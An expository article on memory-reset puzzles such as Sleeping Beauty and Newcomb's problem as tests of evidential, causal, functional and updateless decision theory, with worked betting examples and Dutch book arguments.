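# Cyborg Sleeping Beauty and other memory-reset and self-modification puzzles as tests for decision theories

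## Sleeping Beauty, Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her choice will bring. Philosophers test rival decision theories on thought experiments. In some of these, a drug erases the agent's memory of an earlier episode, so she cannot tell whether she has already faced the same choice. The best known, the Sleeping Beauty problem, began as a question about belief and became a question about action once philosophers gave Beauty something to bet on. Other variants add a being that predicts her choices, or an offer to change the rule by which she makes them. "Cyborg Sleeping Beauty" is a name for the case in which she receives that offer when she wakes during the experiment. The name has no known published source.

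The main theories of rational choice agree about nearly all everyday decisions, but they disagree when an act is correlated with something it does not cause. Memory loss can easily create such a correlation, because the same person then decides twice in the same state of mind.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, gave the puzzle the form most philosophers know. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On Heads they wake her once, on Monday. On Tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget that waking. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads?

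The idea is older than Elga's article. Elga traces it to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Robert Stalnaker learned of such cases from Zuboff and gave this one its name. The game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a version in 1997, in a paper on decision problems with imperfect recall. They gave reasons for two different answers and endorsed neither. Elga specifies in a footnote that the drug returns Beauty's beliefs to what they were just before she first fell asleep. He had no need to say what happens to anything else about her, such as her way of making decisions, but this matters in versions of the problem where she can change how she decides.

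Even if Beauty knew that the coin had landed Tails, she would not know whether today was Monday or Tuesday. A belief about where or when one is, such as "today is Monday", is called a self-locating belief. The dispute is over how such beliefs should affect her credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in Heads.

A halfer assigns Heads a probability of 1/2 when Beauty wakes. Beauty assigned it 1/2 before the experiment and was certain that she would wake at least once, so the halfer argues that she has learned nothing that bears on the coin. A thirder assigns Heads a probability of 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would be Heads wakings, and Beauty cannot tell which kind she is in.

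Elga defends 1/3 with an argument that does not depend on repetition. If Beauty learned that the coin landed Tails, Monday and Tuesday would feel exactly alike to her, so she should find them equally likely. Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday therefore have equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give Heads 1/2. The researchers need the result only to decide about Tuesday, so they could toss the coin on Monday night, and she would then be considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday therefore also have equal credence. All three possibilities are then equally likely, and each gets 1/3.

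David Lewis replied in defense of 1/2. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, sets out Lewis's probabilities and then proposes a third position, which he calls a hybrid and others call double halfing. A double halfer gives Heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after learning that it is Monday.

| | Heads-Monday | Tails-Monday | Tails-Tuesday | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
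|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each row has a drawback. When Lewis's halfer learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tails-Tuesday and rescales the remaining probabilities, which raises Heads from 1/2 to 2/3. If the coin has not yet been tossed, she is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land Heads. Bostrom adds that Lewis counts "it is Monday" as evidence about the coin but not "I am now awake in the experiment", and that Lewis offers no argument for the difference.

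Bostrom objects to the thirder view with a variant in which Tails leads to a million further wakings after Monday. Elga's reasoning then gives Heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,002, and Bostrom finds it absurd to be so confident about a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet. A thirder can accept the figure, because nearly all the wakings in a long series of such experiments would be Tails wakings.

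The double halfer avoids both problems but appears to break the ordinary rule for learning from evidence, under which ruling out Tails-Tuesday must raise the probability of Heads. The LessWrong post *Sleeping Beauty Should Remain Pure* explains Bostrom's reply, which counts five positions Beauty could be in where others count three. Under both Heads and Tails, a Beauty who has been told it is Monday occupies a different position from one who has not, and each has her own consistent set of beliefs. It is unclear whether this saves the rule or only moves the violation elsewhere. The dispute among the three camps remains unresolved, and it carries over to puzzles about what Beauty should *do*.

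### Newcomb's problem

These puzzles also descend from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent has enormous confidence in a being's power to predict her choices. She faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The being has already made its prediction. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

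| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. One act *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one, and avoiding dominated acts seems to be a minimal requirement of rationality. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between these two considerations.

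The calculation requires the predictor's accuracy, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets at 99%.

### Four theories and their formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares also supply a convenient way to compare theories. Three of the four that concern us value an act *a* by one and the same formula:

> EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

Here x stands for whatever the agent has observed, U(o) for how good outcome o is for her, and P(a ↪ o; x) for the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where she does a. The theories disagree about how to interpret the hooked arrow, that is, about what else an agent should imagine as different when she imagines doing something other than what she will in fact do.

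Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the simplest answer. It tells the agent to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. She treats her own act as a piece of news and asks how good the world looks in the light of it:

> EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

The symbol argmaxₐ means the act that maximizes the expression after it, E is expected value under the agent's probabilities P, and V is the value of the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who learns that she has one-boxed can be 99% confident that the opaque box is full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learns that she has two-boxed, the chance of a full box drops to 1%, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she one-boxes. The calculation requires her to give each act a nonzero probability beforehand. An agent already certain that she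 will two-box cannot condition on one-boxing, so EDT cannot compare the two acts.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what the act cannot cause. Its formula needs a causal graph G, a diagram of what influences what, and an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced under the name *do*:

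> CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

To evaluate do(Act = a), the agent sets her act to a directly and updates only what lies downstream of it in the graph. The contents of the opaque box do not lie downstream, so the probability p that the box is full is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes. An agent who can follow this reasoning can also see that the predictor will have followed it, so she should expect the opaque box to be empty. She still takes both, because if the box is empty, two-boxing gets her $1,000 and one-boxing gets her nothing.

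Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both, starts from an observation about calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048, will both show 7336. Neither influences the other, but anyone who reads one display can tell what is on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence: both displays depend on the same function. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like a second calculator working on her decision. The theory therefore tells her to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure:

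> FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The inner FDT(P, G, x) is the name of a variable in the agent's model of the world, which Yudkowsky and Soares mark by underlining its arguments. It stands for the output of her decision procedure given this model and this observation. The graph G now has to show what depends on that variable logically as well as causally. The formula otherwise differs from CDT's in two ways. It intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function instead of on her action, and it includes the observation x in the variable's name instead of conditioning on it. The second change has large consequences when a predictor shows the agent what it has done.

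In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent one-boxes. Setting the variable to "one-box" changes both the act and the prediction, so the box is full with probability 0.99 and the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting it to "two-box" gives an expected payoff of $11,000 by the same calculation.

EDT gives the same figures, so Newcomb's problem cannot separate the two theories, but a puzzle about smoking can. In this puzzle, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also causes fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Without the lesion the risk is 1%, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. On the standard formulation of EDT she refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Agents who follow CDT or FDT smoke. The lesion is not a model of anyone's reasoning, so its presence does not depend on the output of her decision function.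 Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that refined versions of EDT also recommend smoking, but report that the same refinements lead to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

FDT requires reasoning about mathematical impossibilities, a weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. If a procedure in fact outputs "one-box", then its outputting "two-box" on the same input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling something other than 7336. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason from an impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out the right graph of what depends on the procedure as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The graph seems obvious enough in a puzzle with exact copies or a near-perfect predictor. In other cases, anyone applying FDT must first judge what depends on the procedure, and a mistake in that judgment can make the verdict wrong.

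Updateless decision theory (UDT) came out of the discussion forum LessWrong, where Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an algorithm that receives an input and never explicitly revises its probabilities in response. In its later form the theory tells the agent to choose the policy, a rule from observations to acts, that is best by the probabilities she held before any observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this as

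> EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over the possible histories E

where f is a policy and M(f, E) is the probability that history E unfolds if the agent implements f. She finds the policy f* with the highest EU. Then, on receiving an input X, she does f*(X). In Newcomb's problem she sees nothing before choosing that could distinguish one case from another, so there are only two policies to compare (leaving aside randomised ones). "One-box" goes with a full box 99% of the time and is worth $990,000, against $11,000 for "two-box". She one-boxes.

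Dai's own example, Counterfactual Mugging, shows what it means for an agent not to update on what she learns. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On Heads it asks the agent for $100. On Tails it gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on Heads. Suppose the coin lands Heads. An agent who updates on this result sees only a loss of $100 in paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950 if Omega never errs, so a UDT agent pays. According to the LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse when Omega asks, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked early enough. The entry assumes that the agent gives no credence to being a simulation inside Omega's prediction, which matters for puzzles about memory.

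Dai found a fault in his first version, which chose single acts, and choosing whole policies repairs it. Suppose somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers her $10 or $20, but pays nothing if her answer differs from the one she would have given had the coin landed the other way. If she chooses her response to Heads separately, she may settle on $10 because she expects to say $10 after Tails. An agent who compares whole policies chooses "$20 either way", since it pays the most.

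FDT and UDT are similar, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT, like UDT, chooses among policies. The theories still differ in how they model a different decision. FDT uses surgery on a graph. According to the LessWrong entry, which cites Soares, Dai hopes for a method that conditions on the decision, as EDT does, using probabilities that cover uncertainty about logic.

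### What the two puzzles have in common

In Elga's version of Sleeping Beauty, Beauty has no decision to make. The problem resembles Newcomb's if the researchers offer her the same bet each time she wakes. If the coin landed Tails, she receives the offer on both Monday and Tuesday, in the same state of mind, and almost certainly makes the same choice both times. Her present choice is therefore strong evidence about her other choice, but has no effect on it, because the drug prevents Monday's choice from influencing Tuesday's and Tuesday's choice cannot affect Monday's. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is correlated with another instance of the same choice, in the predictor's model of her, but does not cause it.

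Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, connects the two problems through a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Two people who reason identically must choose separately whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Lewis had argued in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Schwarz constructs a game for two clones with exactly the same payoff table as a bet offered to Beauty at each waking. One of his readers objected that twins are separate people with their own money, whereas Beauty harms only herself. Schwarz answered that the payoffs already take account of who cares about whom, so the same reasoning applies whenever the tables match. That seems right for a theory based only on acts, probabilities and payoffs.

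Newcomb's problem can also raise the kind of self-locating uncertainty found in Sleeping Beauty. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) take up an older suggestion that a good predictor may work by simulating the agent, in which case she should wonder whether she is the simulation. If she gives that possibility a credence of 1/2, even CDT favours one-boxing. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, a gain of $1,000,000; if she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is therefore $499,500.

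In their next example, the predictor is only 75% accurate. It tosses a coin, and on Heads it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, without simulating the agent. On Tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The agent therefore faces the choice once on Heads and twice on Tails and can't tell the occasions apart, as in Sleeping Beauty but without the drug. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3.

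With $1,000 in the transparent box, a CDT agent one-boxes on either credence. The credence would matter if the box held, say, $400,000, a figure that is not in the paper. For a CDT halfer, one-boxing then has an expected gain of 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $250,000 and an expected loss of 3/4 × $400,000 = $300,000, so she takes both boxes. For a CDT thirder, the expected gain is about $333,000 and the expected loss about $267,000, so she takes one. The two agents have the same decision theory, information and desires, but they choose differently because of a self-locating belief, so in such a case CDT determines a choice only when combined with a view about credence.

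### Policies, Dutch books and what counts as a test

The usual standard for comparing these two agents is the ex ante optimal policy, which is the policy with the highest expected payoff as judged before the experiment starts. In the example just given, that policy is one-boxing, which is worth $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing, so the thirder acts in line with it and the halfer does not. One-boxing is also the ex ante optimal policy in the standard Newcomb's problem.

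Cooper and colleagues warn that "before the experiment" can mean several moments, and that the difference may matter to a causal theorist. Suppose the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth. Any later commitment to one-box cannot influence the prediction, so a CDT agent planning her policy at breakfast would still plan to take both boxes. Cooper and colleagues therefore judge policies as an evidential theorist would, counting everything correlated with a policy and not only what it causes. The warning matters little for plain bets on Sleeping Beauty, because a policy that Beauty binds herself to before she falls asleep does cause what she does each time she wakes.

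Another test is whether an agent can be led into a guaranteed loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives 60% to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, and $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it does not. She has spent $12 and will collect $10 either way. The loss matters as a sign that her two opinions cannot both be reasonable. In Beauty's case, the bookmaker can spread the bets over several days, selling some before she sleeps and others when she wakes. Schwarz doubts that a loss of this sort is still a sign of unreasonable opinions. He argues that a Dutch book should reveal an inconsistency in how the agent values things, and that a CDT halfer who loses money because she cannot control what she does on the other day has shown none.

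To test a decision theory with a puzzle, we work out what the theory recommends in a fully described case, then judge that recommendation by a stated standard. Either step can fail. The recommendation may depend on an extra assumption, as CDT's did on the choice between 1/4 and 1/3, in which case a bad result counts against the theory and the assumption together without showing which is at fault. Or the theory's defender may reject the standard. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how well its followers fare on average, and by that standard two-boxing is a mistake. Schwarz, reviewing their proposal in *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees that one-boxers end up richer even when both boxes are transparent, but still calls them irrational because each left behind $1,000 she could have taken. Ex ante optimality is not a neutral standard either, because UDT tells the agent to follow the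 policy that looked best at the start. A UDT agent therefore passes by definition whenever the test uses the same starting point and probabilities.

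## What a variant must specify before it can test a theory

The usual version of Sleeping Beauty has enough detail to ask what credence Beauty should have, but not how she should act. For example, it leaves open whether her winnings on different days add up, and whether on Monday she cares what happens to her on Tuesday. Two people can fill these gaps differently, reach opposite verdicts, and mistake this for a disagreement about decision theory.

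A simple bet makes the gaps visible. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, imagines that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. What is the most she should pay? Suppose that she wants the experiment as a whole to make her as much money as possible, and that each extra pound is worth the same to her. At a price of £x she loses x on Heads. On Tails she buys twice, because she cannot tell the two wakings apart, and gains 1 − x each time. Seen from Sunday, the policy of buying is worth

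> −x/2 + 2(1 − x)/2 = 1 − 3x/2

which is zero when x = 2/3. She should buy at any price below about 67p. The only probability in this calculation is the coin's own 1/2, so the price does not reveal whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder when she wakes. It does depend on nearly everything else in the story.

### What the drug does, and what Beauty can tell

Elga's drug returns all of Beauty's beliefs to an earlier state. Other philosophers stipulate only that the drug erases her memory of Monday, or that she cannot distinguish the wakings. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, points out that these weaker stipulations do not settle what she can believe on each day. A drug that erased only her memory of Monday's events might leave a belief about the date intact. If so, Schwarz holds, she should be certain on Monday that it is Monday and on Tuesday that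 it is Tuesday. The coupon is then worth 50p to her on Monday and the full pound on Tuesday, when she is awake only if the coin landed Tails.

A calendar on the wall would tell Beauty what day it is, however well the drug worked. In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2018) blames the difficulty of updating in such cases less on forgetting than on asynchrony, the agent's not knowing exactly what time it is.

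A bet can also reveal which day it is. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, groups the wakings that Beauty cannot distinguish into an information set, and notes that she must have the same options at every waking in the set. If the bet cost 60p on Monday and 70p on Tuesday, she could work out the day from the price. According to Conitzer, some Dutch book arguments fail because they break this rule.

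If Beauty can change how she makes decisions, the description must also say whether the drug undoes that change (a full reset) or erases only her memories (a memory-only reset).

### How the payoffs combine

The coupon is an example of what Conitzer calls an additive game. What Beauty does at one waking changes neither the number of wakings nor what she knows at later ones, and it adds the same amount to her total whatever she does on the other days. In his game Three Awakenings, the effect of one choice depends on the others. The researchers toss no coin. They wake Beauty on three days, erase her memory each time, and have her press Left or Right at each waking. Her payment depends on how often she pressed Right:

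| Times she pressed Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose Beauty follows CDT and assumes that she makes the same choice on both of the other days. Pressing Right today then raises her payment from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on those days, and from $0 to $100 if she presses Right. She therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although pressing Left every day would have earned her $200.

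Nobody disputes that she should give each day a credence of 1/3, so her beliefs are not at fault. Conitzer shows this by adding a biased coin. With probability 99% Beauty plays the game just described, and with probability 1% she plays one that simply pays $100 for each press of Left. A causal theorist with correct credences still presses Right every time and can expect $99. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left every time and could expect $201. Conitzer concludes that payoffs in such games are poor evidence about which credences are correct. He is responding to James Shaw, who had presented another non-additive game in which thirders earn less than halfers and counted this against the thirder.

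Payoffs can also multiply. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, lets Beauty stake a fraction b of her wealth on Tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. Staking everything maximizes her expected wealth, leaving her with four times her wealth if the coin lands Tails and nothing if it lands Heads. If she carries her wealth through many experiments, this policy will eventually ruin her. One Heads experiment and one Tails experiment together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)², so her long-run growth is greatest at b = 1/3, which maximizes this factor.

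Abramowitz thinks the earlier literature was wrong to assume that Beauty should maximize her expected winnings. The criticism applies to games in which she reinvests money. A puzzle-maker can avoid it by stating the payoffs in units of utility, which already reflect how much she would mind going broke.

### Whether Beauty may randomise

Beauty could toss a coin on Sunday and commit to one button for the whole experiment, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, or she could toss a new coin at each waking, which they call a behavioural strategy. The two methods can produce the same results for an agent who forgets nothing. *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010) explains that a forgetful agent can reach some outcomes by only one of them.

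Three Awakenings illustrates the difference. A toss on Sunday only decides whether Beauty gets $200 or $100. Suppose instead that she uses a randomising device at each waking to press Right with probability 15%. She will then press it exactly once in about a third of experiments, and her expected payment rises to about $221, more than she can get by always pressing the same button. Conitzer does not make this calculation. Shaw forbids randomising in his game, and other puzzle-makers should say whether they allow it.

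### Whose payoff Beauty cares about

The price of 2/3 depends on Beauty caring equally about both wakings. Armstrong doubts that we can assume this once she has lost her memory, because on Monday she might not be willing to give up a chocolate to get three on Tuesday. He therefore works out the price for several kinds of agent.

An agent who averages well-being over the wakings counts the gain on Tails as 1 − x instead of 2(1 − x). Her policy is worth −x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 − x, so she pays up to 50p. An agent devoted entirely to some cause pays up to 2/3, because the cause benefits from both coupons. Armstrong calls this second agent non-indexical, meaning that her goals don't refer to "me" or "now". In an earlier blog post, *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, he called her selfless.

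Selfish agents are harder to describe because we must first say who counts as oneself. Armstrong imagines two agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. Both exist on Tails, but only one of them, chosen with equal probability, exists on Heads. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person with her body, so she doesn't care what happens on Heads if only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Beauty regards whoever exists on Heads as herself, because their minds are the same, but on Tails she still cares only about her own gain.

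| What Beauty values | Heads, only Beauty exists (probability 1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being, or a cause | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average well-being | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, physically defined | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically defined | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

The averaging agent's price also depends on whom she averages over. If she includes ten other people who buy no coupons, her price under Armstrong's formula rises to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as she includes more such people.

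A puzzle meant to reveal Beauty's credence through her choices must remove any other influence on those choices. Conitzer suggests a myopic Beauty who receives her reward at once, perhaps as chocolate, and cares only about the next few minutes. In an additive game she can ignore her other wakings, so a thirder would trade up to 2/3 of a chocolate for a coupon worth one chocolate if the coin landed Tails, and a halfer would trade up to 1/2. But Conitzer suspects that such a restricted case may teach us little more than the original question about belief does.

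### Armstrong's theory and self-confirming linkings

Armstrong reaches his prices without assigning any credence on waking. For agents who add or average, he relies on Beauty's ability to commit on Sunday to what she will do later, since her later selves share her aims. Selfish agents do not share aims on Tails, since each wants the money for herself. For them he needs a further principle, that two situations with the same possible combinations of decisions and the same utilities call for the same decision.

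A causal theorist could object that this principle tacitly relies on evidential reasoning, because it treats the other agent's choice as tied to her own. Armstrong anticipates the objection and replies that selfish agents would all gain from a deal to follow the principle. That is a reason for them to make the deal if they could, but it doesn't give a causal theorist who has already woken a reason to keep it.

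Anthropic decision theory extends the approach to agents who are not identical. ("Anthropic" reasoning starts from the fact that one exists, or exists at a certain place and time.) Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on two agents' possible joint decisions, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if believing it would lead both agents to decisions that make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming because twins who believe it both cooperate. "We will decide differently" is not, since twins who believe it both defect. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximizes her expected utility given that linking and the coin's ordinary probabilities.

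Suppose two agents serve the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p more. They can still count on deciding alike at any price below 2/3, or more than 5p above it. In between, the belief that they will decide alike is not self-confirming. The problem is harder when agents have different interests and there are several self-confirming linkings, because they may disagree about which to adopt. Armstrong leaves open how they should divide the gains, so the theory is incomplete here. He describes the theory as a version of UDT and FDT for anthropic problems.

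### Amnesia and copying

The LessWrong post *Iterated Sleeping Beauty and Copied Minds* replaces the drug with a recording of Beauty's mental state. Long after her death, the experimenter uses it to create one copy of her on Heads or two copies, at different times, on Tails. Each copy wakes in the recorded state and cannot tell which copy it is, just as Beauty cannot tell which day it is. The post treats the two experiments as equivalent. Schwarz makes the reverse comparison in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, and says he seems to be alone in doing so. He models Beauty's memory loss as a kind of fission, because on Tails any belief she forms on Monday will also be her belief on Tuesday.

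The equivalence seems right for the agents' uncertainty but less secure for their choices, because two copies, like the twins in a prisoner's dilemma, may have separate money and no loyalty to each other. If the experimenter creates them from scratch, they also have no earlier self who could have set a policy for them. Armstrong addresses the lack of an earlier self by assuming that how a problem arose doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and utilities are the same. On that assumption, the copies should act as an imagined earlier self would have wanted.

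Copying can also make an agent doubt her past. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, considers someone who builds a perfect duplicate of herself and her surroundings and then becomes unsure which of the two she is. Before the duplicate exists, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if she once went to school. Afterwards he sells her another, for 40 cents, that pays $1 if she did not. She is certain to lose 30 cents overall. Schwarz concludes that she should have remained confident of being the original. Amnesia does not create this doubt, because the Beauty who wakes on Tuesday also went to school.

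Schwarz allows the bookmaker to offer the second ticket to the duplicate as well. The duplicate never went to school, so it would gain 60 cents. The original and the duplicate together would then be 30 cents better off, so the bets guarantee a loss only if the original does not care about her duplicate's money.

### False memories instead of amnesia

Some puzzles implant a memory instead of erasing one. The blog post *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* discusses an example that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La by the Mountains (Heads) or by the Sea (Tails). If she goes by the Sea, the guardians replace her memories of the journey with memories of the Mountains. If she goes by the Mountains, they leave her memories alone. She knows all this in advance.

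On the mountain path she is certain of Heads. Once she arrives, she has the memories she would have had either way, so her present evidence seems to support a credence in Heads of only 1/2, as Arntzenius concluded. Ordinary updating cannot lower her credence to 1/2, because it works by ruling out possibilities and never restores them. Yet she has learned nothing unexpected, and her memories are accurate. The dispute between halfers and thirders does not arise here, because she arrives exactly once whichever way the coin lands.

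Schwarz thinks she should stay certain, because nobody should revise a belief in response to news she knew she would receive. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the story to argue that an agent's evidence can include retained facts about the past and does not depend only on her present state. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* proposes a more modest change, treating a past self's beliefs as one more source of information. If forced memory loss has altered the connection to that source, she can account for this in the ordinary way.

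A variant must also specify what the guardians replace. *What if I went by the Sea?* points out that they might replace only the traveller's evidence about the journey, or more than that. A bet shows the difference. Suppose that everyone who arrives can buy one coupon for 40p that pays £1 on Tails. A traveller who gives Tails a probability of 1/2 on arrival always buys, for an expected gain of 10p. Another traveller keeps whatever belief about her route she had on the road, unless the guardians change it. If they replace only her memories, she buys only after coming by the Sea, and her expected gain is 30p. If they replace her belief as well, she is certain she came by the Mountains whichever route she took, so she never buys and gains nothing.

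### A checklist for any variant

Anyone specifying a variant should write down the following before asking what a theory recommends:

- the order of events, with the probability of each chance event and what Beauty knows about the procedure in advance;
- what the drug erases, implants or leaves alone, including beliefs and her decision rule as well as memories;
- which wakings she cannot tell apart, given everything she sees, including the offer;
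- the payoff for every combination of choices across wakings, preferably in utility;
- whether she may randomise, and if so, whether once beforehand or afresh at each waking;
- whose payoffs she cares about, and whether she adds or averages them;
- the moment from which to judge her policy.

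## Betting at each waking

Every time Beauty wakes, the researchers offer her Bet A, in which she gains 11 units of utility if the coin landed Heads and loses 10 if it landed Tails. The payoffs add up over the whole experiment, and Beauty cares only about the total. The drug leaves her unable to tell one waking from another. She can accept or decline but not randomise, and she knows all of this on Sunday. Whether she accepts depends on her credence in Heads and on how her decision theory counts the consequences of accepting.

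### From a credence to a verdict

Take first a halfer who follows CDT. If the coin landed Heads, accepting gains her 11. If it landed Tails, she faces the same offer on another day, and her total depends on what she does then. If she accepts on the other day, accepting now changes her total from −10 to −20. If she declines on the other day, accepting now changes it from 0 to −10. The change is −10 in both cases, so she can leave the other day out of the calculation:

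> 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 10 = +0.5

She accepts.

A halfer who follows EDT has the same credence but treats accepting now as evidence that she accepts on the other day too. Accepting therefore goes with a loss of 20 on Tails:

> 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 20 = −4.5

Declining goes with declining on both days, which is worth 0, so she declines.

A thirder assigns 1/3 to Heads and 2/3 to Tails instead of 1/2 to each. The bet's expected value is then −3 under CDT and about −9.7 under EDT, so she declines it under either theory. Bet B loses the same amount on Tails but pays 30 on Heads, and the four agents split differently on whether to accept it.

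| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | +0.5, accepts | +10, accepts |
| CDT thirder | −3, declines | +3.3, accepts |
| EDT halfer | −4.5, declines | +5, accepts |
| EDT thirder | −9.7, declines | −3.3, declines |
| Policy of always accepting, judged on Sunday | −4.5 | +5 |

The ex ante optimal policy is to decline Bet A and accept Bet B. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer follow this policy, but the CDT halfer accepts Bet A and the EDT thirder declines Bet B.

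The reason is that the agents require different payouts on Heads before they will risk losing 10 at every Tails waking. The CDT halfer requires more than 10, because she never allows for the second Tails waking. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer require more than 20, which is also the break-even payout when the bets are evaluated on Sunday. The EDT thirder requires more than 40, because she allows for the second Tails waking twice, by giving Tails a higher credence and by doubling the loss. Bet A pays between 10 and 20, so it exposes the CDT halfer's error, and Bet B pays between 20 and 40, so it exposes the EDT thirder's.

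The EDT figures assume that Beauty is certain to make the same choice on both days. Suppose instead that accepting now raises her probability of accepting on the other day by r. The loss she associates with accepting on Tails is then 10(1 + r) instead of 20. An EDT halfer still declines Bet A if r is above 0.1, so even a weak correlation is enough. An EDT thirder declines Bet B only if r is above 0.5. With no correlation, EDT and CDT agree.

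A UDT agent judges policies by Sunday's probabilities, so her figures are those in the last row. FDT gives the same figures because an FDT agent sets the output of her decision procedure at every waking together, and under Yudkowsky and Soares's formula she does not revise the probability of Heads when she wakes. These bets therefore cannot distinguish UDT or FDT from CDT with thirding or EDT with halfing.

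### The Dutch book against halfers

A bookmaker can turn the CDT halfer's mistake on Bet A into a guaranteed loss. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*, add a bet on Sunday that costs Beauty 12 on Heads and pays her 13 on Tails. Halfers and thirders both give Heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, so they value this bet at +0.5 and accept it.

| | Heads | Tails |
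|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | −12 | +13 |
| Bet A on Monday | +11 | −10 |
| Bet A on Tuesday | asleep | −10 |
| Total | −1 | −7 |

The argument comes from Christopher Hitchcock's 2004 article *Beauty and the bets*, where he offered it as a reason to be a thirder. He used stakes of 15 on Sunday and 10 at each waking, so the halfer lost 5 however the coin landed.

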